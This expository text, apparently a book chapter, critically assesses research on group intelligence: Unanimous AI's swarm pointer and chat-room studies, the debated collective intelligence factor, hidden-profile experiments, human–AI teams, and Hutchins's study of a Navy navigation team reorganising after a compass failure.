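Louis Rosenberg's company Unanimous AI sells software meant to give groups of people live feedback, which they don't get when their separate guesses are simply averaged. It has named two methods after swarms. In "artificial swarm intelligence" (2015), people pull a shared pointer towards an answer. In "conversational swarm intelligence" (2023), people talk in small chat rooms while AI agents relay points from one room to another.

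### Pulling a shared pointer

*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the main medical test of the pointer, in which radiologists looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each radiologist viewed the X-ray on one screen. A second screen showed a round puck surrounded by five ranges for the chance that the patient had pneumonia: 0–5%, 5–25%, 25–65%, 65–85% and 85–100%. Each used a mouse to move a magnet that pulled the puck. They could not talk and did not know who was pulling which way, but they could all see where the puck was going and could change their minds.

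A magnet pulls harder the closer it is to the puck. The puck keeps moving, so people who stop adjusting their magnets soon lose influence. A central server combines the pulls but weights them unequally. *Artificial Swarm Intelligence employed to Amplify Diagnostic Accuracy in Radiology* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2018) says the software infers each person's conviction from how their magnet moves, and distinguishes "entrenched", "flexible" and "fickle" participants. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check the weights.

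The group has its answer when the puck reaches one of the ranges, usually within a minute. The software then turns the range into a single probability by averaging the midpoints of all five ranges, with these weights:

weight of a range = (pull towards it)² / (sum of the squared pulls towards every range)

If the pull towards 5–25% is three times the pull towards 0–5%, and nobody pulls in any other direction, the weights are 9/10 and 1/10. The midpoints are 15% and 2.5%, so the result is 13.75%. This last step, a weighted average, is ordinary aggregation, and any gain from it doesn't depend on the radiologists having influenced one another.

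### X-rays and knee scans

In the 2018 study by researchers from Unanimous AI and Stanford, eight radiologists judged 50 X-rays. They were right 82% of the time when they used the pointer together, and 73% of the time on average when they worked alone. But the study did not compare the pointer with a vote or an average of their individual answers, either of which might have done as well.

Patel and colleagues added that comparison. They split 13 radiologists from Stanford and Duke into two groups that judged the same 50 X-rays. The table shows how many they got right.

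| | Group of seven | Group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Typical radiologist alone | 37 | 39 |
| Majority vote | 39 | 40 |
| Average of their separate estimates | 40 | 40 |
| Shared pointer | 42 | 42 |

The pointer got two more X-rays right than the plain average did in each group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Patel and colleagues report a significant difference for the two groups combined, but combining them counts every X-ray twice. The pointer was hardly better than the average at ranking the X-rays from least to most likely to show pneumonia. The radiologists also had more time to think about their pointer answers, because they had already studied each X-ray and written down an estimate.

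The US National Science Foundation paid for part of the study. Four of its authors worked for Unanimous AI, while the others controlled the methods and analysis.

Combining the radiologists with a diagnostic program produced a larger improvement. The program alone was right on 82% of the X-rays. It caught more cases of pneumonia than the pointer groups but raised more false alarms. When the researchers replaced its 20 least certain diagnoses with those of the pointer groups, accuracy rose to about 91%. Combining sources that made different mistakes helped here, as it did with the mixture of AI models in the previous section.

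Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues (2022), who all worked at the University of California, San Francisco, ran the closest thing to an outside test of the pointer. In *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists*, they had three experienced radiologists check 36 knee scans for damage to the meniscus, a pad of cartilage, and compared the results with what surgeons had found inside the knees. Shah calls the study a research collaboration with Unanimous AI in *Using a digital Swarm® platform to improve consensus among radiologists*, so it was not fully independent.

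By majority vote, the radiologists judged nearly every knee damaged, including 13 of the 15 that surgeons had judged healthy. On whether a knee was damaged, the majority vote was correct for 23 of the 36 knees, the most confident radiologist for 25, and the pointer for 27. The pointer's answers were wrong for two damaged knees that the majority had identified, but right for six more healthy ones.

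Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few scans to show a statistically significant advantage. The pointer session was also the radiologists' second look at the scans, 15 days after the first, and no group looked twice without the pointer, so practice could explain any advantage. Results from five trainees give some reason to doubt that practice explains everything, because they agreed with the surgeons more closely when all five used the pointer on their second reading than when three of them used it on their third. But the smaller group could also explain that difference.

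### Passing arguments between rooms

The pointer works only if someone has already listed the possible answers. Unanimous AI's chat platform, Thinkscape, also allows open-ended discussion. Its design is based on the observation that conversation works best among four to seven people and gets worse as the group grows. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (2023) compares the AI agents to a fish's lateral line, the organ it uses to sense its neighbours' movements.

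Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, used the platform to give groups of about 35 people an intelligence test. Each question in the test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, shows a pattern with a piece missing and eight candidates to fill it. A group answered as follows:

1. The platform divided the group into seven rooms of five. Everyone saw the same question, but could chat only with the people in their room and its AI agent.
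2. The agent followed the conversation and picked out the main points, such as a reason for choosing a particular piece.
3. Matchmaking software chose another room to receive a point, and the agent there put it into the chat as an ordinary contribution. People could then accept it, dispute it or ignore it.
4. Meanwhile, the software estimated from the messages how strongly people supported each of the eight answers. After four minutes, the answer with the most support across all the rooms became the group's answer.

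The agents passed on what people had said and added no ideas of their own. On one question, a wrong answer led at first. The right answer overtook it after 62 seconds, fell back, and took a clear lead only after 106 seconds. An early lead is therefore less decisive than on an ant trail, because people can argue against the leading answer.

The groups got 80.5% of the questions right, while 35 people who took the test alone averaged 45.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues convert the groups' score into an IQ of 128, on a scale where the average person in the sample scores 100. They also simulated a vote by randomly drawing people's separate answers, sorting them into rooms, and taking the most popular answer in each room and then across rooms. The vote got 64.1% right, an IQ of 115.

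The remaining gap of 16 points is large, but it has at least three possible causes. The simulated voters did not discuss the questions, their votes did not count for more when they were confident, and no agents relayed discussion points between rooms. Additional groups that talked in rooms of five with the agents switched off would have shown whether the agents helped. Without that comparison, ordinary conversation in small groups could explain the whole gain.

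Other tests of the chat rooms have a similar limitation. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023), about 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. Their error was 12% using the chat rooms and 25% when their survey answers were averaged. The test used only one jar, so the better estimate may be luck. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (2024), groups of 25 to 30 chose fantasy football players over 11 weeks and did better than 66% of people who chose alone. That figure by itself does not show whether the chat rooms did better than a simple average.

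*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent with baseball fans, recruited online, who predicted games in groups of four or five. In half the groups, the agent followed the chat, searched the web for facts the group seemed to lack, and added them to the conversation. Groups with the agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without it. The agent made no significant difference when groups predicted whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure.

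The bookmakers' odds are a reason to be cautious about the result on winners. They implied win rates of 56.2% for teams picked with the agent's help and 55.1% for those picked without it, so by that measure the agent improved the choices by only about one percentage point. The rest of the gain came either from insight that the odds did not reflect or from luck. Luck matters a good deal here because several rooms were predicting the same 17 or so games.

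The baseball study and the intelligence-test study each had four authors, three of whom worked for Unanimous AI. The fourth on both was Ganesh Mani of Carnegie Mellon University. Both studies used the company's platform, and neither paper names an outside funder. A test of the chat rooms by people with no connection to the company would be much more persuasive.

### Interaction or a better vote?

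A group may do better than a majority vote only because its confident members count for more. Software can do this without any interaction, through a confidence-weighted vote. If people judge independently and know how likely they are to be right, the best weight for someone whose chance of being right is c is

log(c / (1 − c))

Suppose three people are trying to tell whether a coin is fair. One is 90% sure that it is biased, and the other two are each 60% sure that it is fair. By majority vote, they would call it fair. The first person's odds are 9 to 1 that it is biased, and the others' odds are each 1.5 to 1 that it is fair. Since 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) is 4, by weighted vote they would call it biased, with odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

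Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, compared group discussion with calculated votes in seven groups of three students. Each student saw a different rapid series of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it. The three then discussed their answers. Confidence-weighted votes calculated from their private judgements were as accurate as the discussions, while plain majority votes were less accurate.

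Radiologists looking at the same X-ray are not independent in this way because, as Meyen and colleagues point out, a poor image can mislead all of them. A weighted vote might still match the pointer. The average in the X-ray study gave some weight to confidence, since an estimate of 95% moves an average further than one of 55%, and it came within two X-rays of the pointer. Patel and colleagues had the private estimates needed to calculate a weighted vote but did not report one. The knee study comes closer to separating the effect of interaction from that of confidence, because the pointer did better than the most confident radiologist. However, following the most confident radiologist is a cruder rule than a weighted vote, in which two fairly confident people can overrule a more confident colleague.

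Reasoning problems are different because a good argument can change the mind of someone who is confident and wrong. In one such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who give the wrong answer are typically more than 80% sure of it. If four people are 80% sure of 10 cents and one is 95% sure of 5 cents, a confidence-weighted vote will choose 10 cents.

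In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave 42 students three such problems, each followed by another student's written argument. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched to it 45% of the time, and no student switched from the right answer to a wrong one. In later experiments with live discussion, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident.

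Seeing other people's answers helps much less with such problems. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. The puck conveys even less, since it shows only which way the group is leaning.

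The company's own figures fit this pattern. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which groups using the pointer scored 14 IQ points higher than individuals on the same kind of intelligence test. The chat groups gained 28 points, and the simulated vote, which involved no interaction, gained 15. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but it suggests that discussion helps with reasoning problems in a way that the pointer does not. This is evidence for letting people argue, and it would apply equally to groups meeting in person.

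### Whether these groups are swarms

The puck's feedback is modelled on that of honeybees. Support builds for an answer while people can still change sides, and it fades unless they keep renewing it, much as a scout's dancing does. The puck also allows a form of stigmergy, because each pull moves it and so prompts the next pull. But a scout bee inspects the site herself, while a radiologist who follows the puck learns only what the others think. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a senior colleague, but not the temptation to follow the majority. Everyone also sees the state of the whole group, and a central server sets how much each pull counts.

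The chat rooms are closer to a swarm in one respect, since each person deals with a few others and never sees the whole discussion. But the messages passed between rooms are claims with reasons that people can question, and central software routes them and declares the result. Collective intelligence is the better name for both methods, if the group outperforms its members. The company no longer relies only on the comparison with swarms. Unanimous AI describes its field as "hyper-communication technology" in *"Thinkscape All-Hands" Allows HR Leaders to Do the Impossible* (2026), a press release for a version of the chat platform aimed at employers.

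## Small teams and the measurement of group ability

Rosenberg's chat groups scored an IQ of 128, but only on one kind of puzzle. A person's IQ is informative because people who are good at one kind of mental problem are usually good at others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman documented in 1904. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether the same is true of groups. If it is, a team that solves puzzles well will also tend to plan and negotiate well.

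### One factor from many tasks

The two studies involved 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, typing and planning a shopping trip. Each group then played draughts against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

To look for a general ability, researchers first calculate the correlation between the groups' scores on each pair of tasks. Factor analysis then finds the single weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between groups. If teams that type well also tend to plan well, one total can capture a lot. In the simplest case, where k tasks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first factor captures this share of the differences:

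(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five unrelated tasks, r is 0 and the share is 20%, because the factor can always account for one task's worth of the variation. In the first study, the average correlation was 0.28, which gives a share of (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or 42%.

The main factor explained 43% of the variation in groups' scores in the first study and 44% in the second, while the next factor explained only 18% and 20%. Woolley and colleagues named the main factor c, for collective intelligence, and noted that the equivalent factor in individual intelligence tests usually explains 30–50%. But five tasks with nothing in common would have given 20%, so 43% is less impressive than it sounds. A stricter calculation, which excludes variation specific to a single task, gave 31% and 35%.

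A group's c score correlated at 0.52 with its result at draughts and also predicted the quality of the architectural designs. The members' own intelligence did not significantly predict either. The table shows how c related to other features of the groups.

| | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of the members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
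| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Inequality in speaking turns | −0.41 |

Social sensitivity here means the score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Women scored higher on it than men, which largely explains why groups with more women did better. Electronic badges counted speaking turns in some groups, and among these, the groups where a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

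None of these relationships is strong. Social sensitivity accounts for about 7% of the differences in c, and unequal turns for about 17% (the squares of their correlations with c).

The c factor also compares groups with one another, not with their own members. A team could beat most other teams at every task and still do worse than its best member would have done alone, so a high c is not enough to show that a group is collectively intelligent in the sense of outdoing its members. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* (2022) treats research on such gains, known as synergy, as a separate stream.

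### The dispute over the factor

Barlow and Dennis looked for the factor in groups that worked online and did not find it (*'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, LSE Business Review, 2017). They had 86 groups use Gmail chat to brainstorm, choose among alternatives, negotiate, and complete a task that combined all three. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, so a group's success at one task did not predict its success at another. When 91 people did the same tasks alone, however, a general factor appeared. Barlow and Dennis concluded that the 2010 studies had measured an ability to work well face to face.

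Text chat can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) found the collective intelligence factor in groups that could communicate only by typing. Social sensitivity predicted it equally well online and in person. The choice of tasks may matter more. A later review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues found that one factor fitted well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but tasks involving planning, creativity or conflict needed several factors.

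Even where the factor appears, it may explain little about a particular task. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, raised this objection after reanalysing six samples. In the first 2010 study, for example, c accounted for 74% of the differences in groups' scores on visual puzzles but only 14% of the differences in brainstorming scores. Credé and Howardson also suspected that some groups had made little effort. A group that doesn't try will do badly across the tasks, which makes them look related even if they draw on different abilities. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation and that their critics had misread the evidence on individual tasks.

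A more basic objection is that c may just be the members' own intelligence. From three studies of small groups, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta concluded that the members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Their tasks resembled those in ordinary intelligence tests, which probably raised the figure, because one clever member can often solve such a puzzle for the whole group but can't negotiate on everyone's behalf.

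Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, compared the two explanations across the published studies. They found that c correlated at 0.26 with performance on later tasks, while members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06. However, the IQ figure comes from just five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses had put it at 0.28, so c may predict a group's performance no better than an ordinary IQ test given to each member. Rowe and colleagues also found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part.

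The main reply to the critics is a larger meta-analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, c. How a group worked together was the best predictor of c, followed by the members' individual skill. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, says the way a group worked was about twice as important as its members' skill. The weight given to skill is a partial concession, since the 2010 paper had given members' ability a much smaller part. All 22 studies were the team's own and used the same set of online tests, so they show that the factor is reliable in those tests, but not that other researchers would find it with different ones.

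*Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams* (Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, 2019) pooled 13 studies by several research teams and found separate factors for creativity, resolving conflict and carrying out tasks, rather than one general ability. The average correlation between types of task was almost exactly zero. This is hard to reconcile with a count by Rowe and colleagues, who used many of the same studies and found that 163 of 171 correlations between tasks were positive. Graf and colleagues sorted the tasks into five broad types and adjusted for whether teams met in person, which may have removed some of the correlation. But most of the correlations Rowe and colleagues counted were below 0.3, so a general ability, if it exists, is weak.

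Independent tests have mostly been too small to settle the matter. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 student groups and preferred a model with two factors, one for vocabulary and one for solving problems, generating ideas and remembering. It fitted better than a single-factor model, but still poorly by the usual standards. Social sensitivity did not significantly predict group scores, but its correlation with them was 0.27, practically the same as in 2010, and 29 groups are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from chance.

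By late 2025, the factor's defenders had also moved away from the idea of a single undivided ability. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) used a dataset with the same numbers of studies, groups and people as the 2021 meta-analysis, and found that a model with three narrower abilities under the general one fitted best. The two sides now disagree mainly about which parts group ability has and whether anything general connects them. A team that does well at one structured task is somewhat more likely to do well at another, but a manager who needs a negotiating team would learn more from watching it negotiate than from its results on other tasks.

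### Facts that only one member knows

The c factor identifies which groups do well but does not explain how a group could know more than its members. Research on hidden profiles, which began 25 years earlier, addresses that question directly. A hidden profile is a decision task in which the group can find the best option only if members share facts that each of them alone knows.

Suppose three people have to choose a firm to repair a roof, and all their facts are equally important.

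| | In favour of Ann's firm | In favour of Ben's firm |
|---|---|---|
| All three know | It is insured | It is cheap, it is local and it can start on Monday |
| Only the first member knows | It did good work next door | |
| Only the second member knows | It gives a ten-year guarantee | |
| Only the third member knows | It specialises in this kind of roof | |

Each member knows two facts in favour of Ann's firm and three in favour of Ben's, so all three members prefer Ben's. Together they know four facts in favour of Ann's and three in favour of Ben's. They would vote unanimously for the wrong firm, and weighting the votes by confidence would not help. To choose the right one, they have to tell one another what they know.

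Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explained why this often fails. A fact that several people know is more likely to come up because any of them might mention it. If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one person has a 40% chance of coming up, while one known to all three has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³). In the roof example, the members would on average hear 2.4 facts in favour of Ben's firm and 2.0 in favour of Ann's, so even an honest discussion would tend to favour Ben's. People also tend to recall and argue for facts that support the option they already prefer, which makes the bias worse.

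Stasser and Titus tested this with students who chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. In some groups of four, every student read all the facts, and 83% of these groups chose A, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In other groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, though the four students together still had every fact about every candidate. These groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion, and memory tests afterwards showed that the discussion had mostly preserved the students' one-sided views.

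In that experiment, "best" meant only that more of the facts favoured A. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) instead asked groups of three a question with a right answer: which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups again spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many of the unshared facts they discussed.

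Familiarity among members can help a group. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups that included people who knew one another did best when important clues were unshared. Strangers tended to combine their separate opinions, whereas familiar groups pooled their information. Combining opinions is enough when everyone has the same clues, and it can cancel out individual mistakes. It fails on a hidden profile because the members' opinions are all wrong in the same way.

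### Memory, attention and reasoning

The three abilities in the 2025 model are collective memory, attention and reasoning. Collective memory is largely knowing who knows what, so that a question about roofs goes to the person who has worked on roofs. Attention is keeping track of who is doing what, so that two people don't write the same page while nobody checks the budget. Reasoning covers how members agree on goals and adjust them when they disagree.

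Kommol and colleagues found that the model fitted especially well in established groups. This makes sense, because strangers who meet for an hour can't learn much about one another's expertise. It also fits the crime experiment, in which people who knew one another were better at pooling clues. But the names of the three abilities are an interpretation of patterns in test scores, and other researchers have proposed different divisions.

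Managers can influence all three. They can keep a team together long enough for its members to learn one another's strengths, or write down who knows what if the team is new. They can give each part of the work a named owner so that it is easier to track. They can also ask everyone what they know before asking which option they prefer, since people who have declared a preference tend to argue for it. Allowing enough time for discussion may also help. According to the University of Kansas's *Shared Information Bias*, groups concentrate more on facts everyone already knows when they are in a hurry to finish, and less when they care about making the best possible decision.

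Equal speaking turns may help too, because members who never speak can't contribute facts that only they know. But nobody assigned the 2010 groups to take equal turns, so the correlation doesn't show that requiring equal turns would improve a group's performance. Members might share the conversation more evenly when they are all competent, and even with equal turns, they could still repeat the same facts.

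Some experimental evidence supports changing how groups coordinate. Jordan Barlow's unpublished doctoral thesis, which Rowe and colleagues included in their 2021 review, compared 64 ordinary online groups with 65 that received help in structuring their coordination. A general factor appeared only in the groups that received help, and it accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores. Barlow used only three tasks, however, so the factor would have accounted for about 33% even if the scores were unrelated.

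### Teams with AI members

Nobody appears to have published a direct test for a general factor in teams of AI agents or in mixed teams. Researchers would need to give many teams the same range of tasks and check whether scores on different tasks were correlated. They would also have to deal with the objection Bates and Gupta raised about people. If some teams ran a strong language model and others a weak one, the strong teams would probably do better at most things, and a factor would appear even if teamwork made no difference. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare teams that ran the same model but organised their work differently.

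*Superminds Test* (2026), a method for evaluating societies of AI agents with structured tasks, cites the 2010 finding of a single factor in human group ability as an established result and models its approach on that work. Because the finding is disputed, researchers testing AI teams would be wise to report results for each task as well as any overall score.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) comes closest to measuring group ability in teams that mix people and AI. People's scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI model, and the ability to work well with it was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were good at inferring what others think tended to work better with the model, which is similar to the role of social sensitivity in human groups. However, the ability to work well with AI is a skill of individuals and not of a team.

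Other studies have looked at what makes teams with AI agents succeed. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) tested a system of team hierarchies with eight language models on 25 simulated wildfire tasks. The system improved performance by a similar proportion whichever model the team ran, and medium-sized models did better under it than large ones. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found that adding members to a simulated team of humans and AI agents could make it perform worse if nothing coordinated them. Combining a shared memory with a rule that a designated member must approve certain actions improved results, most clearly in teams of three. Because the human participants were simulated, real people might respond differently to the approval rule.

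Whether teams of people and AI outdo their members seems to depend on the task. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which such combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although they gained in creating content. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, found that mixed groups beat both all-human and all-AI groups at a word-guessing game. A single game can't show whether the same groups would do well at other tasks, as a general factor would predict.

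### Why this research doesn't need swarms

Researchers can measure c, explain a hidden profile and advise a manager without using the idea of a swarm. Each member of a team of three knows the task and can see and hear the whole team. Members can state facts, give reasons and ask questions. Measuring c doesn't depend on whether anyone is in charge, since a team with a strict chair takes the same tests as one without. *Collective intelligence in teams* also leaves out estimates by crowds, because they involve a different level of analysis.

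Group size and feedback explain much about ants but little about small teams. A hidden profile needs only three members, who can gain from talking because they hold different facts. The three people choosing a roofer all preferred Ben's firm before they met, so weakening the feedback between them would not help, even though their bad choice can resemble that of an ant colony stuck on the long branch.

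## A ship's navigation team that reorganised itself

In the early 1980s, a US Navy ship lost its main compass in a narrow channel. Its navigation team had no time to stop and decide how to reorganise, but it still found a new way to divide its work. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and psychologist, happened to be filming on the bridge. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991), he argues that the team arrived at the new arrangement before any of its members had thought of it. If so, the team reorganised itself a little like termites building a pillar, even though its members were trained and could talk to one another.

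Hutchins told the story again in a book, *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which calls the ship the *Palau* and gives the crew false names. He had gone to sea to study how individuals think at work, and he realised only after his first study period aboard how much of the thinking was spread across the team.

### How the team fixed its position

To find, or "fix", the ship's position near land, the crew measured the directions, called bearings, of three landmarks. Each bearing gives a line on the chart through the landmark and the ship. Two lines are enough to fix the position, and the third is a check. The three lines seldom meet at one point, so they usually form a small triangle. A large triangle indicates an error.

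One person can do all this if he isn't too rushed, as Shalizi notes in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a 1998 review of the book. But close to shore the Navy wanted a fix every few minutes, so the crew split the job. Some sailors sighted the landmarks and reported the bearings by telephone. A bearing timer told them when to look and wrote the bearings down. The plotter set each bearing on a long-armed protractor, laid the protractor on the chart and drew the line.

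Hutchins uses the term distributed cognition for the study of thinking that takes place across people and their tools, without assuming that remembering, calculating or spotting mistakes must happen inside one head. Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, gives the example of a shortcut for finding a ship's speed. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes is doing 15 knots. The navigator only has to measure the distance on the chart and drop two zeros. Someone did the hard part long ago by choosing the units and working out the rule, and most navigators who use it don't know why it works.

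### The arithmetic after the breakdown

The ship's gyrocompass, which points to true north, had let the crew read true bearings directly. When an engineering failure disabled it, they could measure only relative bearings, which are angles from the direction in which the ship is pointing. To convert these, they needed a magnetic compass and a sum:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

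Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world. Deviation is the error caused by magnetism in the ship itself. It changes with the ship's heading, and the crew could look it up on a card near the compass.

The table shows the sum for three landmarks, with made-up figures in degrees.

| | First landmark | Second landmark | Third landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
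| Compass heading | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| Deviation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Variation | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Relative bearing | 241 | 300 | 30 |
| Total | 483 | 542 | 272 |
| True bearing (minus 360 if the total is above 360) | 123 | 182 | 272 |

Each landmark takes three additions this way, so a fix takes nine, and some totals also need a subtraction. The plotter already had to draw the lines and judge the triangle, so he did not have time to do the extra arithmetic alone.

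But the first three numbers are the same for every landmark as long as the ship doesn't turn. Someone can add them once to get 242, then add each relative bearing to that, which takes five additions instead of nine. The sum, 242, is also the ship's true heading, so one man can work it out and pass it to another who doesn't need to know about deviation or variation. If someone starts by adding the variation to the first relative bearing, he gets 255, which he can't reuse for the other two landmarks.

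### From confusion to a routine

The team found the efficient method through what Hutchins calls a rather chaotic search, trying various ways of doing the sum and of sharing it. The book's chapter on the incident divides the search into four stages. At first, the order of the additions depended on which numbers were available. Then the crew began to rely on mediating structure, Hutchins's term for something that guides a person through a task, such as a remembered formula. In the third stage, they partly separated the sum into reusable pieces. Finally, they settled into a stable routine in which the division of work between the men matched the natural divisions of the sum.

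According to Hutchins, the division of labour changed because each man dealt with what looked to him like a problem in his own part of the job, although some of these changes seem to have been deliberate. Suppose the bearing timer has the compass heading while the plotter is still drawing the last line. The timer may as well add the variation while he waits, since one number is easier to remember than two. The plotter then has less to add, and after this happens a few times he expects the sum. Neither man needs to have considered how the team should divide the calculation.

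A manager redesigning the work would instead write out the whole formula, notice that three of its four terms are the same for every landmark, assign those to one man and the rest to another, and tell both what to do. Hutchins says the team's solution looks like just what one would hope for from such a designer, so an observer who saw only the finished routine would probably assume that somebody had planned it.

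Hutchins's evidence against a plan is that, in the recordings, the team used the new arrangement before its members showed that they understood it as one, although they may have come to understand it afterwards. This is good evidence that nobody announced a plan, but weaker evidence that nobody had one, because a recording can't show that a man saw a better method and quietly started to use it. He would still have needed the others to fit in with him, which would have been difficult to arrange without speaking.

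### The missing three degrees

While the division of labour was changing, the crew were using a formula that wrongly left out the deviation. They plotted 38 lines, enough for about a dozen fixes, before anyone noticed. An error of three degrees moves a line by about 105 yards if the landmark is a nautical mile away, which matters in a narrow channel. The triangles formed by the lines grew, probably because the deviation changed as the ship turned.

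The plotter, who was swearing at the size of the triangles, checked the lines and found nothing wrong. He then laid the protractor on the chart and turned its arm slightly clockwise about the first landmark, which made the triangle smaller. A slight clockwise turn about the second landmark helped too. He said the third bearing aloud, "one two zero", and began to set it on the scale, then drew in his breath and put the protractor down. He checked the deviation card, came back and told the others to "add three to everything". With three degrees added to each bearing, the lines formed a small triangle.

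Hutchins concedes that the 1995 book did not explain how the plotter found the missing term. The 2010 account suggests that the plotter could still feel the clockwise turns in his hands when he looked at the scale, where turning clockwise means a larger number. This may have given him the idea of adding a small amount, though the account labels the main steps as speculation. In *Robust Embodied Navigation*, Hutchins proposes more generally that the way navigators use their bodies helps the team adapt. A simpler possibility is that the plotter remembered something every navigator is taught, after the triangles had led him to look for it.

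The next exchange shows why it helps to be able to give reasons. The bearing timer asked whether they were adding three because they were now using relative bearings. The plotter said no, they were adding it because the ship was on a southwest heading. If the bearing timer had kept his own explanation, he might have gone on adding three after the ship turned, when the right correction was different. The plotter's instruction alone would have been enough to fix the current position, but knowing the reason, the others could also tell when to stop following it.

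The team gradually recovered its ability to plot accurate positions, and the *Palau* anchored safely.

### How far the team was a swarm

The change in the division of labour fits the description of swarm intelligence quite well. Each man responded to the numbers and delays he met, and nobody's instructions specified the resulting pattern. Hutchins begins the 2010 account by comparing human groups to insect colonies, because both can have properties that no member has. Beni's word "unknowingly", which seemed to exclude most human groups, also applies here in a limited way, because the men did not know that they were redesigning the team, although they knew that they were a team and what it was for.

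Almost everything else about the team was unlike a swarm. The Navy had chosen the goal, the ranks and the original procedure, and had trained the crew in all of them. The correction for deviation came from one man's expertise and spread because he told the others. The team was also too small for the statistical effects that matter in an ant colony, where a few workers can wander off without affecting the result. Without the plotter, the team could not have fixed the ship's position.

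The team depended on traces as well as speech. The lines on the chart prompted the search for an error, and the deviation card near the compass held measurements sailors had made earlier. This resembles stigmergy, but a termite doesn't need training to respond to scented mud. The card was in plain view while the crew plotted all 38 lines, but it had no effect until someone realised it was relevant.

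Collective intelligence is the better term for the team's performance as a whole if one man could not have kept up with the fixes. That seems likely, because the extra arithmetic overloaded the plotter, but nobody tested it. This is also a single incident, so it doesn't show whether the same crew would have been good at other tasks.

### Did the organisation discover the solution?

Hutchins writes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did. In his review, Shalizi objects to this way of talking about groups. He sees the chart as a tool for the sailor in charge of the fix, much like a notebook, rather than as the ship's own mental picture of where it is. He argues that everything Hutchins found could be a case of ordinary individuals solving problems in an unusual setting, and that the book has no real theory of how people think together. He also notes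 that the evidence comes from one task in one navy, which has had centuries to refine its procedures.

The objection is convincing for the chart, which the plotter could read and understand by himself. It is weaker against the account of the division of labour, which does not need a group mind. Several people each changed a habit, and the changes happened to fit together and work better than the old arrangement, though none of them designed the result. The phrase "discovered by the organisation" is misleading because it suggests that something other than the crew was looking for an answer.

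### When local adjustment works

The cargo handlers at Southwest Airlines also made sensible local choices, but those choices jammed the busiest stations. One difference is that a handler who moved a parcel to a more direct flight caused trouble for people in another city, while a man on the bridge who passed on the wrong number, or passed it on too late, held up someone standing close enough to complain.

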